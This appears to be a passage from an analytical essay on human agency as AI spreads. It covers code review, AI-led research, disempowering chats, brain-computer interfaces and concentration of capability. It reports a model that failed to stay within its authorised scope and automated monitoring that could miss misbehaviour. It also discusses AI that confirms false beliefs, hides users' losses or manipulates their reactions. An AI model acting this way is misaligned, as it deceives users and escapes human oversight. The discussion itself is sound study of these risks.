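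People still reviewed more pull requests than before. For every 100 pull requests before the increase, there were about 310 in April 2026. The percentages imply that people reviewed 89 of the original 100 and about 211 of the 310. But the number that no person reviewed rose ninefold, from 11 to about 99.

This is an obvious loss of human control, but quality may not have fallen. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. Perhaps human reviewers had been catching few serious errors, or automated review caught most of them instead. The researchers warn that their measures miss defects that take longer to appear and code that becomes harder to maintain. Such small or slow changes in quality would matter to an accounting firm too, because an error in this year's books can stay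 hidden until a tax inspection.

Public projects show a similar but less regular decline in review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations that develop AI. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use. The rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for pull requests with signs of AI use, but this difference disappeared when the analysis gave every contributor equal weight. A few very active people may therefore account for most of the gap.

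The review rate fell below 30% for people who ran fleets of agents. Their rate was already lower than other developers' before such agents existed, at about 50%, so the agents can account for only part of the gap. These figures count only formal reviews, so agent-written code counts as unreviewed even if the developer running the agents read every line.

Findings differ on whether AI slows code review. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to completion. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests were merged faster on average than people's, perhaps because the agents had narrower tasks. *On Autopilot?* (2026) suggests that fast merges may also reflect a lack of close review, since most of the open-source pull requests it studied that combined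 human and AI work closed without any explicit review.

Developers also use AI to help review code. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of respondents had used it to understand a pull request or guide their review, and 13% to 23% had let it write review comments autonomously. Most said they checked whether AI comments on the code they reviewed were valid. Respondents who used AI for review did not report less trouble with the volume of reviews. But developers with too much to review may be more likely to turn to AI, so the survey can't show whether it helps them.

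Human review became scarce at the company that He and colleagues studied, as Catalini and colleagues had predicted. But the company responded mainly by letting more changes through without human review, so being scarce gave its reviewers little bargaining power.

### More code but fewer extra releases

Writing more code is useful only if it leads to software that people want. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from one year earlier, when fewer people used AI, and compared what happened afterwards.

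Code-completion tools raised programmers' commits, or saved sets of changes, by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer raised the total gain to 140%, and adding agents that work alone raised it to 180%. The number of projects developers worked on rose by only 50%, and software releases rose by only 30%.

The 180% and 30% figures cover slightly different sets of tools. Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers did not estimate how agents that work alone affect releases, because those agents can't release software themselves. The fairer comparison is therefore 140% more commits with 30% more releases. The gap is still large, and it fits the idea that human work at later stages limits the benefit of faster work at earlier ones.

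Demirer and colleagues measure how strong this limit is with the elasticity of substitution, which describes how easily one input can replace another. An elasticity of zero would mean that code and later human work had to come in fixed proportions. They estimate 0.25. If the two started with equal weight and the amount of human work stayed fixed, a single stage would then produce at most

2^(1/3) ≈ 1.26

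times as much, even with unlimited code. Equal weights are only an illustration, but they show how quickly extra code stops helping.

The extra software also attracted few extra users. Demirer and colleagues found a broad increase in new apps across four large app marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them. More of the new apps failed to reach even a modest audience. The apps may have been worse, or people may not have had time to discover them.

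This is somewhat encouraging for anyone who hopes to stay useful by directing AI. Testing, deciding what is ready and working out what customers want still held back production, so people who could do these things were valuable. However, the study measured quality only indirectly and left out software that companies write for their own use. It also doesn't show whether people were doing the later stages well or merely slowly.

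### Who leads AI research

AI companies track how much their own research depends on people. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Such figures come from companies that sell these systems and want governments to take the pace of progress seriously.

Raj's *AI is now building AI* explains the scale behind this figure. The scale, from Epoch AI, runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where AI works with no person involved. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", a person gives a broad instruction and supervises while AI does most of the task. In August, more than 90% of Anthropic's research was at AL3 or above, and none of the areas it measured had reached AL5.

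So even the 26% is work that a person started and supervised. The figure is also uncertain. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic based it on Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that such measurements lack a standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky.

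The supervision covers far more activity than people can read. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform. An automated monitor checked their actions in advance and blocked about one decision in 47,000. Another system flagged about 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reached a person.

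This kind of supervision depends on the automated systems choosing the right 50 cases. If they consistently overlook one kind of misbehaviour, it may go unseen, however carefully staff read the cases they receive. Supervision also requires systems that stay within set limits. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, in internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

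A company can hand much of its work to AI without speeding up to the same degree. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic considered its research significantly faster with AI, but did not yet believe it was moving twice as fast. One likely reason, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, is that human code review had become the limiting step there too.

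OpenAI's figures show more directly how often people had to step in. Help Net Security reported in September 2026 that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours by OpenAI's agents had needed human intervention. This is also the company's own measurement, and it excludes failed tasks. OpenAI's October figure of 35% for tasks of that length includes them, so the two figures don't show a trend.

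Neither company's figures measure the quality of the research. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested the quality of AI research in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using what they call shadow evaluations. They gave an agent the main question from a good research paper that was not yet public, so the agent could not look up the findings. The researchers who wrote the paper, who had spent months on the same question, then graded the agent's answer.

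The test used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about how to control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when data no longer resemble what a model was trained to handle. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of AI use and separate funds for computing.

The agents did all the engineering. They read the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People fixed one software bug, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing, but did none of the research. Most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors, which proved too pessimistic.

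The original authors still rejected both papers, which scored 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents had started with sensible ideas, close to those of the original authors, but gave them up after small, weak tests. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both finished with more than half of their AI budget unspent.

The agents also made poor use of good criticism. They asked other AI systems to review their drafts, and these reviews raised many of the faults that the human experts later found. But the reviews listed the fatal problems among many minor ones, and the agents qualified their claims instead of taking the new approach they needed. A human supervisor who told them that the dataset was too small and that they should start again might have made a large difference, though the study did not test this.

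The result warrants caution. The sample was only two papers, the graders knew that AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own methods. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and found nearly all the same failures, but companies have since released stronger models. If AI reviewers can reliably recognise poor research, developers could also use their verdicts to train agents to do better.

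Anthropic's 26% and these two rejections can both be right. A company's research includes many tasks with a clear measure of success, such as making a model train faster, and agents do well at those. Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents questions where part of the work was deciding what would count as an answer. They don't know how much of the progress at leading AI companies depends on such questions. If very little does, people could lose most of their role in AI research while agents are still poor at open-ended problems.

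### How people use AI in conversations

Programmers and AI researchers are unusual workers, so larger samples are useful even when they contain less detail. Anthropic classifies a conversation with Claude as automation if the user hands over a whole task or mainly passes error messages back until the result works. It classifies a conversation as augmentation if the user develops the result with Claude, asks for explanations or has Claude check their work.

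Anthropic's Economic Index of September 2025 put automation at about 50% of use on the company's chat service, compared with 77% among businesses that connected their own software directly to Claude. In the next index, 52% of chat conversations from November 2025 were augmentation and 45% were automation. People who talk to Claude themselves therefore split their use fairly evenly, with no steady movement towards automation.

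The business figure matters more for jobs, because a company that builds Claude into its software can process thousands of documents without anyone starting a conversation. But Anthropic sees only what passes through Claude. A firm's use would still count as automation if a person checked every result afterwards, and a chat user who asked for three explanations and then accepted a wrong answer would count as an example of augmentation. The shares measure how people interact with Claude, not whether they improve the result or keep control of it.

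In *Who's in Charge?* (January 2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues looked for loss of control in people's conversations with AI. They used Claude to classify about 1.5 million conversations from its chat service. Two of the researchers had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, but this paper is about individual agency. It counts a person as disempowered if her beliefs about the world become less accurate, if her value judgements stop being her own, or if she acts against her values.

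Severe cases were rare, though milder ones were much more common. About 1 in 1,300 conversations had a serious potential to distort what the user believed, for example because Claude confirmed a conspiracy theory. About 1 in 2,100 could seriously distort her values, as when Claude morally judged her partner and she adopted its judgement. In about 1 in 6,000, Claude might take over her actions, for instance by writing a personal message that she sent unchanged.

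These shares are small, but at the rate for distorted beliefs, 100 million such conversations would include about 77,000 severe cases. In the study, users also tended to rate conversations with disempowering potential more favourably than others, so training an AI on user ratings might make the problem worse.

Most of the classifications describe potential harm, because researchers reading a conversation can't see what the user did next. They also can't tell whether the user would have believed or decided the same thing without AI. The study covers only one company's chat service, and it could miss a supermarket manager who gradually adopts her AI's goals over months if no single conversation looks alarming.

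### How much involvement workers want

Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,500 workers in 104 American occupations for *Future of Work with AI Agents*. Between January and May 2025, they asked about 844 tasks that can be done on a computer, and workers rated only tasks they knew from their own jobs. A separate group of 52 AI experts judged what AI agents could do at the time.

Shao and colleagues created the Human Agency Scale for this survey. It has five levels, and a higher level means a task requires more human involvement, not that the arrangement is better. The examples in the right-hand column apply the scale to an accountant's work.

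| Level | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | AI handles the task entirely on its own | AI matches payments to invoices, and she is not involved |
| H2 | AI needs a little human input to do its best | She answers a question about one unusual payment |
| H3 | Person and AI are equal partners and do better together than either would alone | They work out the tax treatment of a sale together |
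| H4 | AI needs human input to complete the task | She settles a dispute over a contract before AI can finish the accounts |
| H5 | AI can't function without continuous human involvement | She advises a worried client while AI looks up figures |

Shao and colleagues consider H1 and H2 suited to automation and the other three levels suited to augmentation. Work that Anthropic says Claude "leads" would probably be around H2, since a person mainly gives an instruction and supervises.

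H3 was the most common choice in 47 of the 104 occupations (45.2%). The wording of the question weakens this as evidence of support for partnership with AI, because workers had to say how much collaboration would be *needed* to complete a task effectively. Someone might answer "moderate" because she wanted to stay involved or because she didn't trust AI to do the task properly. H3 is also defined as a partnership that outperforms either the person or the AI alone, which workers had no way of testing.

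In a separate question, workers rated how much they would want AI to do a task for them completely. They were positive about automating 46.1% of the tasks, even after being prompted to think about losing their jobs or their enjoyment of the work. Among those at least moderately in favour, the most common reason, given in 69% of answers, was to free up time for more valuable work. Many workers therefore want AI to take over some of their tasks so that they can spend more time on others, which assumes that their employers will still need them to do those other tasks.

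In recorded interviews, 28% of participants expressed fears or other negative feelings about using AI in their daily work. Of these, 45% mentioned a lack of trust in its accuracy or reliability, 23% the loss of their jobs, and 16% the absence of human qualities. The last group included people who wanted to keep creative control or make their own decisions. More reliable AI would weaken the most common objection, but some people would still want to decide for themselves.

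Employers and investors mostly decide which tasks workers keep, and workers' wishes have had limited influence on what companies build. Shao and colleagues matched start-ups backed by the investor Y Combinator with the tasks their products address. In 41% of these matches, workers had little desire to automate the task. The ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for only 1.26% of Claude use in a sample from around the start of 2025.

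## Connecting brains to AI and what trials have measured

Most people direct AI by typing to it and reading its replies, and software developers can no longer read everything it produces. Supporters of merging with AI think people will lose control of it unless they get a faster, more direct connection, usually through a brain-computer interface.

### The case for merging

Altman predicted in *The Merge* (2017) that people would build superhuman AI unless they destroyed themselves first. He expected humans and AI to fight if both wanted to be the dominant species. He called a merge "probably our best-case scenario" because it would put both on the same team. His idea of merging ranged from electrodes in the brain to a close friendship with a chatbot.

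Elon Musk, who founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016, worries more about speed. He argues that people already extend themselves with phones and computers, but typing with their thumbs is a very slow way to express thoughts. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he estimated that a person's output, averaged over a day, is below one bit per second. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Musk hopes implants will eventually carry a million bits per second so that people can keep up with AI.

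In *Humanity's Next Leap* (2024), the policy writer Dean Ball compares AI to writing, which let people examine chains of reasoning too long to hold in memory. He expects everyone to command the AI equivalent of a company with ten staff, then a hundred, then a thousand. He thinks augmenting the brain is probably the only way to keep up with the resulting flood of information, though he admits nobody knows whether it would be enough. He concentrates on devices that don't require surgery but doesn't endorse any particular technology.

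In *Phase Lock*, a manifesto on brain-computer interfaces, Pugnet (2026) presents the most ambitious version of this idea. He contrasts "alignment-by-control", which constrains AI from outside, with "alignment-by-integration", which couples it directly to human values and intentions. He thinks control can work for a few more years but that only integration will last.

Together, these writers make three claims, each of which needs its own evidence:

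- **Faster output:** a device could get a person's instructions to a machine more quickly than her hands or voice can.
- **Training signal:** recordings of brain activity could teach AI what people want, including things they can't put into words.
- **Enhancement:** a device could improve thinking itself, for example by making someone aware of connections between ideas that she had missed.

Nearly all the trials so far have tested faster output, and mostly in people who can't use their hands or voice.

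### How devices read from the brain and write to it

Neurons communicate through brief electrical pulses. An electrode next to a neuron can pick up each pulse, which gives the clearest signal but requires surgery. Aleph's *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026) estimates that even 1,000 electrodes capture at most 0.001% of the brain. This is enough to move a cursor, because the neurons that control the hand lie close together, but the activity behind a plan or an opinion is spread across the brain.

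Some implants don't pierce the brain. Synchron puts its device inside a blood vessel, and Precision Neuroscience (2026) lays electrodes on the brain's surface. Precision reports almost 100 patients so far, but is still preparing a long-term study.

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical signals through sensors on the scalp, after the skull has weakened and blurred them. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the brain's magnetic fields, which pass through bone with little distortion, but the scanner is too large to wear.

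Ultrasound measures brain activity indirectly. Active neurons receive more blood, and sound waves that scatter off red blood cells show where it is flowing. Ultrasound could cover most of the brain in fine detail, but blood flow takes seconds to respond to a change in activity.

Writing to the brain is harder than reading from it because a device has to create a pattern that the brain can use, usually with a current that makes many nearby neurons fire at once, whereas reading software only has to recognise a pattern that the brain already produces. Stimulation can produce a sense of touch, but nobody has used it to put an argument or a new idea into someone's brain. In a 2021 experiment by Sharlene Flesher and colleagues, a paralysed man used his brain signals to control a robotic arm while other electrodes gave him a sense of touch in his hand. With this artificial touch, his median time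 for handling an object fell from 20.9 seconds to 10.2.

### What implants have achieved

In 2006, John Donoghue's team reported that Matthew Nagle, a man paralysed from the neck down, could use an implant to move a cursor and open email. Researchers now often measure such control by asking the user to click on a target square in a grid. The speed in bits per second is

B = log₂(N − 1) × (correct clicks − wrong clicks) / t

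where N is the number of squares and t is the time in seconds. On a grid of 900 squares, each correct click is worth about 9.8 bits, so 8 bits per second requires about 49 correct clicks a minute and no mistakes.

Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), a French summary of the company's own publications, reports that able-bodied people using a mouse average 8 to 10 bits per second. Several Neuralink participants have reached that range, and one passed 10 in his first week. Participants have also typed up to 40 words per minute by imagining finger movements that stood for letters.

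For the people in these trials, the gain in individual agency is large. In January 2024, Noland Arbaugh became the first person to receive Neuralink's implant. Before the implant, he moved a cursor with a stick in his mouth, according to *The Merge*, Vance's profile of him for LIFE magazine. He has since gone back to studying.

Speech implants decode the movements a person tries to make with the mouth and throat. In 2023, Francis Willett and colleagues reported that a woman with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling muscles, could produce 62 words per minute. About 24% of the words were wrong with a 125,000-word vocabulary. A year later, Nicholas Card and colleagues achieved a 2.5% error rate for a man with ALS, who talked at about 32 words per minute in ordinary conversation. A later preprint about the same man reported around 56 words per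 minute and nearly two years of use at home.

These typing and speech results can be converted roughly into bits per second. English carries only about one bit per letter, because context makes most letters easy to guess. At five letters per word, *w* words per minute is therefore about *w*/12 bits per second.

| Method | Users | Words per minute | Rough bits per second | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
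| Imagined handwriting, implant (2021) | one man with paralysed hands | 18 | 1.5 | under 6% of letters |
| Attempted speech, implant (2023) | one woman with ALS | 62 | 5 | 24% of words |
| Attempted speech, implant (2024) | one man with ALS | 32 | 3 | 2.5% of words |
| Imagined finger movements, Neuralink | fastest participants | up to 40 | 3 | not stated |
| Ordinary speech | healthy speakers | about 160 | 13 | – |

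Cursor control now roughly matches a mouse, but speech implants are still much slower than a healthy voice. Two companies have recently reported progress on speech. In September 2026, Paradromics (2026) announced that the first person with its Connexus implant had answered open-ended questions in her own words and spoken to her grandchildren by phone. Neuralink has a speech trial called VOICE, and Chip.pl's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026) reports that one participant used his implant to instruct an AI agent based on the chatbot Grok.

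This connection between a Neuralink participant and an AI agent is the closest anyone has come to the kind of merging Musk describes, but the participant is still directing the AI. The participant sends a command, and the agent carries it out on a computer, as it would a typed one. Neuralink has not published detailed figures on the connection's speed, accuracy or reliability.

### Durability and harm

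Some of the threads in Arbaugh's brain pulled back in the weeks after his operation, so Neuralink had to change its software to restore his control. Tesla Mag reports that the company then made further changes and got a better signal in 18 of its next 20 participants.

Neuralink also claims that its device has caused no serious harm. It had 21 participants in January 2026, too few to rule out a true rate of serious harm as high as about 13% per person (the upper end of a 95% confidence range), even if none was seriously harmed. The longest published safety record comes from BrainGate, an academic project that began in Donoghue's laboratory. Its researchers reported in 2023 on 14 people who had implants for a combined total of more than 33 years. They counted 68 device-related harmful events, six of them serious. No one had a brain infection or needed the device removed for safety reasons.

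A person who can't speak may reasonably accept surgical risks such as bleeding and infection, but someone who can type has much less to gain from the same surgery.

Neuralink's next trial is also for patients, in this case people with ALS. On November 25, 2026, the company announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had let it start LINK, a pivotal trial, which is one designed to support an application to sell the device. Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026) reports that the trial will measure how well participants control digital devices, how much independence they gain and whether the implant stays safe and reliable. Neuralink said it had worked with more than 30 participants by then. *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* (Silverman, 2026) points out that the FDA has approved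 the trial but not the implant, and that the company did not say how many people would take part or how long the trial would run.

### Connections without brain surgery

A merge for the general population would probably need a safer device. *Scientists decode typed sentences from brain activity without surgery* (Dolan) describes an experiment in which Meta's researchers used EEG or MEG to record the brain activity of 35 healthy volunteers as they typed memorised sentences. With the MEG recordings, the researchers' system, Brain2Qwerty, got 29% of the characters wrong on average and 18% wrong for the best participant. The keyboard the volunteers were using recorded the same sentences faster and more accurately.

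In another experiment with healthy adults, at Yale, participants steered a video-game character using a brain scanner that took one image every two seconds. The Brighter Side of News' *New brain-computer interface lets users control a video game with their thoughts* reports that they learned in less than an hour when the system used patterns already common in their brains, but couldn't in the same time when it required unfamiliar ones. If this is generally true, engineers can't simply choose any brain pattern to control a device.

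Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded in a personal capacity, has raised $252 million to find a different approach. Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans* describes a plan to put proteins into neurons so that ultrasound can detect their activity more clearly. The device might at first sit just outside the membrane around the brain, and perhaps one day outside the head. The company hasn't explained how it would deliver the proteins. It would probably use gene therapy, but no existing gene therapy spreads widely enough through the brain. According to Observer's *Sam Altman's Latest Startup Takes On Elon Musk's Neuralink* (2026), Merge Labs is thinking "in decades rather than years".

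Other start-ups are also working on ultrasound. *'The pieces are finally in place'* (Constantin, October 2026) reported that Bridge Neurotech had raised $13.5 million to read the brain without surgery. Aleph has produced a detailed image of the blood vessels in a living brain through an intact skull. The image doesn't show what the person was thinking, and Aleph says that the best ultrasound recordings of brain activity were made after surgeons had removed part of the skull.

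### Whether anyone has shown better reasoning

Nobody has shown that a brain-computer interface makes healthy people reason better. Neuralink's participants are people with paralysis or ALS, and the experiments with healthy volunteers measured typing and control of a game. *Ethical considerations for the use of brain–computer interfaces for cognitive enhancement* (Seth, 2024) discusses implants that improve thinking as a prospect rather than an existing treatment.

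The closest results concern memory. In 2018, Youssef Ezzyat and colleagues detected when epilepsy patients were likely to forget a word and stimulated their brains at those moments. The 25 patients, who already had electrodes for medical reasons, became about 15% more likely to recall words from a list. Some researchers have found that weak currents through the scalp help healthy people learn arithmetic, but results are mixed. Getting faster at arithmetic also may not help people judge unfamiliar problems.

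A convincing test of enhancement would give healthy people unfamiliar problems and the same AI system, which half would use through a brain-computer interface and half through a screen. Like the experiments on human-AI teams, it would also need to test the AI working alone.

### The ten-bit limit

Even a perfect device for faster output might not help much. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, published in *Neuron*, Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated how much information people express through their behaviour. A fast typist at 120 words per minute transmits about 10 bits per second, by the same conversion used in the table. People who memorise a scrambled Rubik's cube and solve it blindfolded process about 12 bits per second. Zheng and Meister found similar rates in many other tasks, although the senses take in around a billion bits per second.

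If people decide at about 10 bits per second, speech and typing are already fast enough to communicate their decisions. Zheng and Meister therefore predict that an implant would let Musk's brain communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, and suggest that he could use a telephone instead. Neuralink's cursor results fit this prediction so far, since its best participants perform about as well as people using a mouse.

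Musk's estimate counts against his argument. If people send, on average, less than one bit per second over a day but can type or speak at about ten, they leave the existing channel idle more than 90% of the time.

The supermarket manager might gain little from a device that sent her decisions instantly. If she spends two minutes reading and thinking about each purchase and 10 seconds entering her decision, she can make about 221 decisions in eight hours. The device would raise this to 240, a gain of about 8%, while her AI agents could produce thousands more purchases for her to consider.

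The neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski object that the brain handles far more than 10 bits per second. Someone walking over rough ground constantly adjusts dozens of muscles without deciding to, and Zheng and Meister's examples mostly leave out this kind of control. An implant that tapped into it might help a person operate a robotic body, but it would not help her choose a supplier or set a goal, because those depend on slower thinking.

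Ball's essay suggests a better reply. Someone planning an essay may sense connections between ideas that would take her hours to explain, and Ball imagines AI reading all those ideas and connections and writing the essay in seconds. People can also picture a face in an instant that they could hardly describe in words. In such cases, the bottleneck is the time needed to express a thought. But the reply depends on the thought being complete before the person expresses it, and many writers find out what they think by writing. The reply would gain support if people using an interface could convey a design or an argument they had not yet put into words, and then confirm that the result was what they had meant.

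Zheng and Meister's estimate is a weaker objection to the training signal, because people react to things without deciding to. A reaction that a device reads correctly 80% of the time carries at most 0.28 bits if approval and disapproval are equally likely. That is very little for one choice, but a device could collect thousands of reactions a day without the user having to do anything.

### Coupling as a substitute for alignment

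Pugnet hopes brain signals will let AI learn human intentions directly instead of inferring them from what people write and do. Thorsten Zander coined the term "passive brain-computer interface" for devices that read a person's mental state without any effort from that person. In Existential Hope's *We could teach AI empathy using brain signals. Here’s how*, he calls this work "the only promising technology" that could really solve the alignment problem.

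Researchers at KAIST, a South Korean university, and Microsoft Research Asia have built an early version called Neural Value Alignment. The system uses EEG to distinguish two kinds of surprise, according to *Учёные научили ИИ получать обратную связь об ошибках напрямую из мозга человека* (2026), an article on the technology site iXBT. One occurs when a robot pursues the wrong goal, such as bringing coffee to a person who asked for water. The other occurs when it uses the wrong method, such as walking to the kitchen tap when a bottle of water is on the table. The AI then changes either its goal or its method. The researchers have demonstrated this only in simulations.

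Such a signal could save the supermarket manager a lot of explaining. If her agents dropped a small farm to save money, her reaction might show them that they had misunderstood the goal. But she can react only if she knows about the farm, and she also has to understand what is happening. In the persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, people could hardly tell false claims from true ones, and a person deceived by an AI would produce the brain signals of someone who is satisfied.

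Training on these signals could also reward the wrong behaviour. An AI that learned to avoid surprising its user might do what she wants, or it might hide her losses and describe its decisions soothingly. Anthropic's study of disempowering conversations suggested that developers already face this problem with user ratings. Brain signals would be harder for the user to fake, but an AI could still learn to manipulate the feelings behind them.

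The software that interprets the signals can also change the message. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) explains that such devices will need AI that can interpret intent from "limited and noisy signals". When a signal is unclear, a decoder combines it with what it expects the user to want. Suppose it expects the manager to drop a farm with 95% probability. Her brain signal then favours keeping the farm by four to one. The probability that she wants to drop it becomes

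(0.95 × 1) / (0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 4) ≈ 83%

The decoder would still send the instruction to drop the farm. If she saw the order and watched what happened to it, she could correct the mistake. If the device acted at once, or she had got used to trusting it, the AI's guess would replace her decision.

Writing to the brain would let a machine change what its user wants. In 2014, Mariska Mantione and colleagues described a man who received deep brain stimulation for obsessive-compulsive disorder. He had never been much of a music fan, but with the stimulator on he developed a passion for Johnny Cash. When its batteries ran down, he went back to his old favourites. The effect was unintended, and he enjoyed the music. But a company that could cause such a change deliberately could influence users more directly than any chatbot conversation. Asking the user whether she approved would be a poor check,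 because the stimulation could also change her answer.

A device that only reads the brain could still help someone influence its user, by showing which messages affect her most. Zander warns that social networks might exploit people's unconscious reactions. Radsch (2026), in *The Battle for Cognitive Liberty in the Age of Corporate AI*, complains more broadly that a few companies are building systems that shape what people perceive and prefer. As evidence that the merge had already begun, Altman's essay said that phones control people and that he found the algorithms very hard to resist. By that description, the merge was already reducing individual agency.

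Anna Wexler, a neurotechnology researcher, says neural data can't yet reveal private thoughts and shows nothing that companies couldn't learn in other ways (quoted in SoylentNews, 2026). Designers can limit what a device picks up. In 2025, Erin Kunz and colleagues decoded sentences that people only imagined saying, and tested a system that stayed locked until the user thought of a password. The lock protects thoughts the user doesn't want to send, but it doesn't stop the AI from influencing the user once the device is unlocked.

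Pugnet could answer that people may lose control of AI anyway, so an imperfect connection is better than none. That argument is reasonable for a device that gives a person an extra way to object. But connecting an AI that pursues the wrong goals to a brain doesn't make it safe, and if it can write to the brain, it could do more damage. Altman's idea of a single team has the same weakness, because sharing a body with a person would not by itself give the AI a reason to care about them. People would still have to align the AI, and also protect the person from it.

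An experiment could test the narrower claim that brain signals help. Researchers could train one assistant on people's stated preferences and another on the same preferences plus brain recordings, then let both act in new situations. Once people had full information and time to reflect, the researchers could ask them which decisions they endorse. If the second assistant did no better, the case for integration as a route to alignment would be much weaker.

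### Device development and the pace of AI

Merging with AI could protect people's influence only if the devices were ready in time. In 2011, Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording found that the number of neurons scientists could record at once had doubled about every seven years since the 1950s. At that pace, going from a thousand neurons to a million would take about 70 years. Neuralink plans to move much faster. In 2025, it announced a goal of more than 25,000 recording channels per implant by 2028.

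Between January and November 2026, the number of participants in Neuralink's trials grew from 21 to a little over 30. If the length of tasks AI systems can complete doubled every four months, it would have grown almost sixfold over the same period. Participant numbers and task length measure different things, but the comparison matters because merging with AI is supposed to help people keep up with it. Most of the estimates based on METR's and OpenAI's tasks suggest that AI systems will be able to do a month's work by some point between 2028 and 2032. By then, Neuralink may be selling an implant to people with ALS, while Merge Labs expects its work to take decades.

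AI could shorten the wait. OpenAI plans to help Merge Labs with scientific models, and better software is already improving the performance of existing hardware. The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours* reports that Neuralink has trained decoders on more than 50,000 hours of recordings from its participants. When Neuralink transferred a decoder from one participant to another with 99% of its parameters unchanged, the transferred decoder outperformed the second person's existing one. New users might therefore need less time to set up their implants. But software can't replace the ten years of follow-up needed to show whether an implant is still safe after a decade, and a healthy person would have good reason to wait for those results.

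The most extreme form of merging is whole-brain emulation, which would copy the workings of a brain onto a computer. An emulated person might think faster than a biological one, so the ten-bit limit might not apply to her. People disagree about whether she would be the same person as the original. According to The Nation, Altman has said he would love to have his brain uploaded and has signed up with a company called Nectome for when he dies. In 2024, scientists published a complete wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many, and a map of the connections doesn't show how to make a working copy.

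## Concentration of capability among a few augmented people

An implant or a set of AI agents might let one person keep up with AI while others fall behind. That would preserve her individual agency, but people's collective influence would depend on how many of them could get the same help.

Suppose 100 people each produce one unit of output, so any five of them produce 5% of the total. If AI multiplies everyone's output by 10, the five still produce 5%. But if those five get a system that multiplies their output by 1,000, and the other 95 get one that multiplies theirs by 10, the five produce 5,000 of 5,950 units, or 84%.

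AI augments all 100 people in both cases, and the 95 become ten times as productive in both. Only access differs. If each of the five gains *r* times as much from AI as each of the others, their share of output is

r / (r + 19)

| How many times more the five gain (*r*) | Their share of output |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 10% |
| 10 | 34% |
| 19 | 50% |
| 100 | 84% |

A large share of output doesn't automatically bring political power. All 100 people still have one vote each, and five rivals might keep one another in check. But the five could outspend everyone else on lobbying and persuasion, and if they worked together, the other 95 would have few ways to put pressure on them.

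### How an early lead grows

Rich people currently have trouble buying talent. Drago and Laine explain that exceptional ability is rare, that people who lack it struggle to recognise it in others, and that those who have it often care more about their own projects than about pay. Investors therefore hand large sums to unknown founders, which gives people without capital a way to gain influence. AI that matched the best people would remove these obstacles. A buyer could run as many copies as she could pay for, and an investment fund could start hundreds of AI-run companies without having to find founders.

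Even a short lead could then give a lasting advantage. Suppose the five people's better system becomes available to everyone after a year, and that each person spends half her output on computers during that year. The five then own computers worth 2,500 units, and the other 95 own computers worth 475. If output is now proportional to the computing a person can use, the five still produce 84% of the total, although everyone has the same system.

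This assumes that a hundred times as many computers do a hundred times as much work. If output rose only with the square root of computing power, each of the five would produce ten times as much as each of the others, and the five's combined share would fall to 34%. Concentration therefore depends heavily on how quickly the returns to extra computing diminish.

Drago and Laine fear that such leads would become permanent, so that a family might owe its position to an uncle who once worked at OpenAI. They doubt that politics would correct this and cite *The Great Leveler*, a history that concludes that large falls in inequality have come from total war, revolution, state collapse and pandemics. They also expect gaps between countries, because a government that paid its citizens a basic income would probably not pay foreigners.

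Newcomers have often overtaken people with old fortunes, but many did so through talent, and Drago and Laine expect AI to close that route. Their prediction would look wrong if people with little money kept overtaking established companies as AI improved.

While people still direct AI, differences in talent could concentrate work among a few of them. In a town with 400 businesses and ten accountants who each have time for forty clients, the limit on the best accountant's time keeps the other nine in work. If AI lets her handle all 400, every business can hire her, even if she is only slightly better than the others. The economist Sherwin Rosen described this effect in 1981 to explain why a few performers earn so much once recordings can reach everyone.

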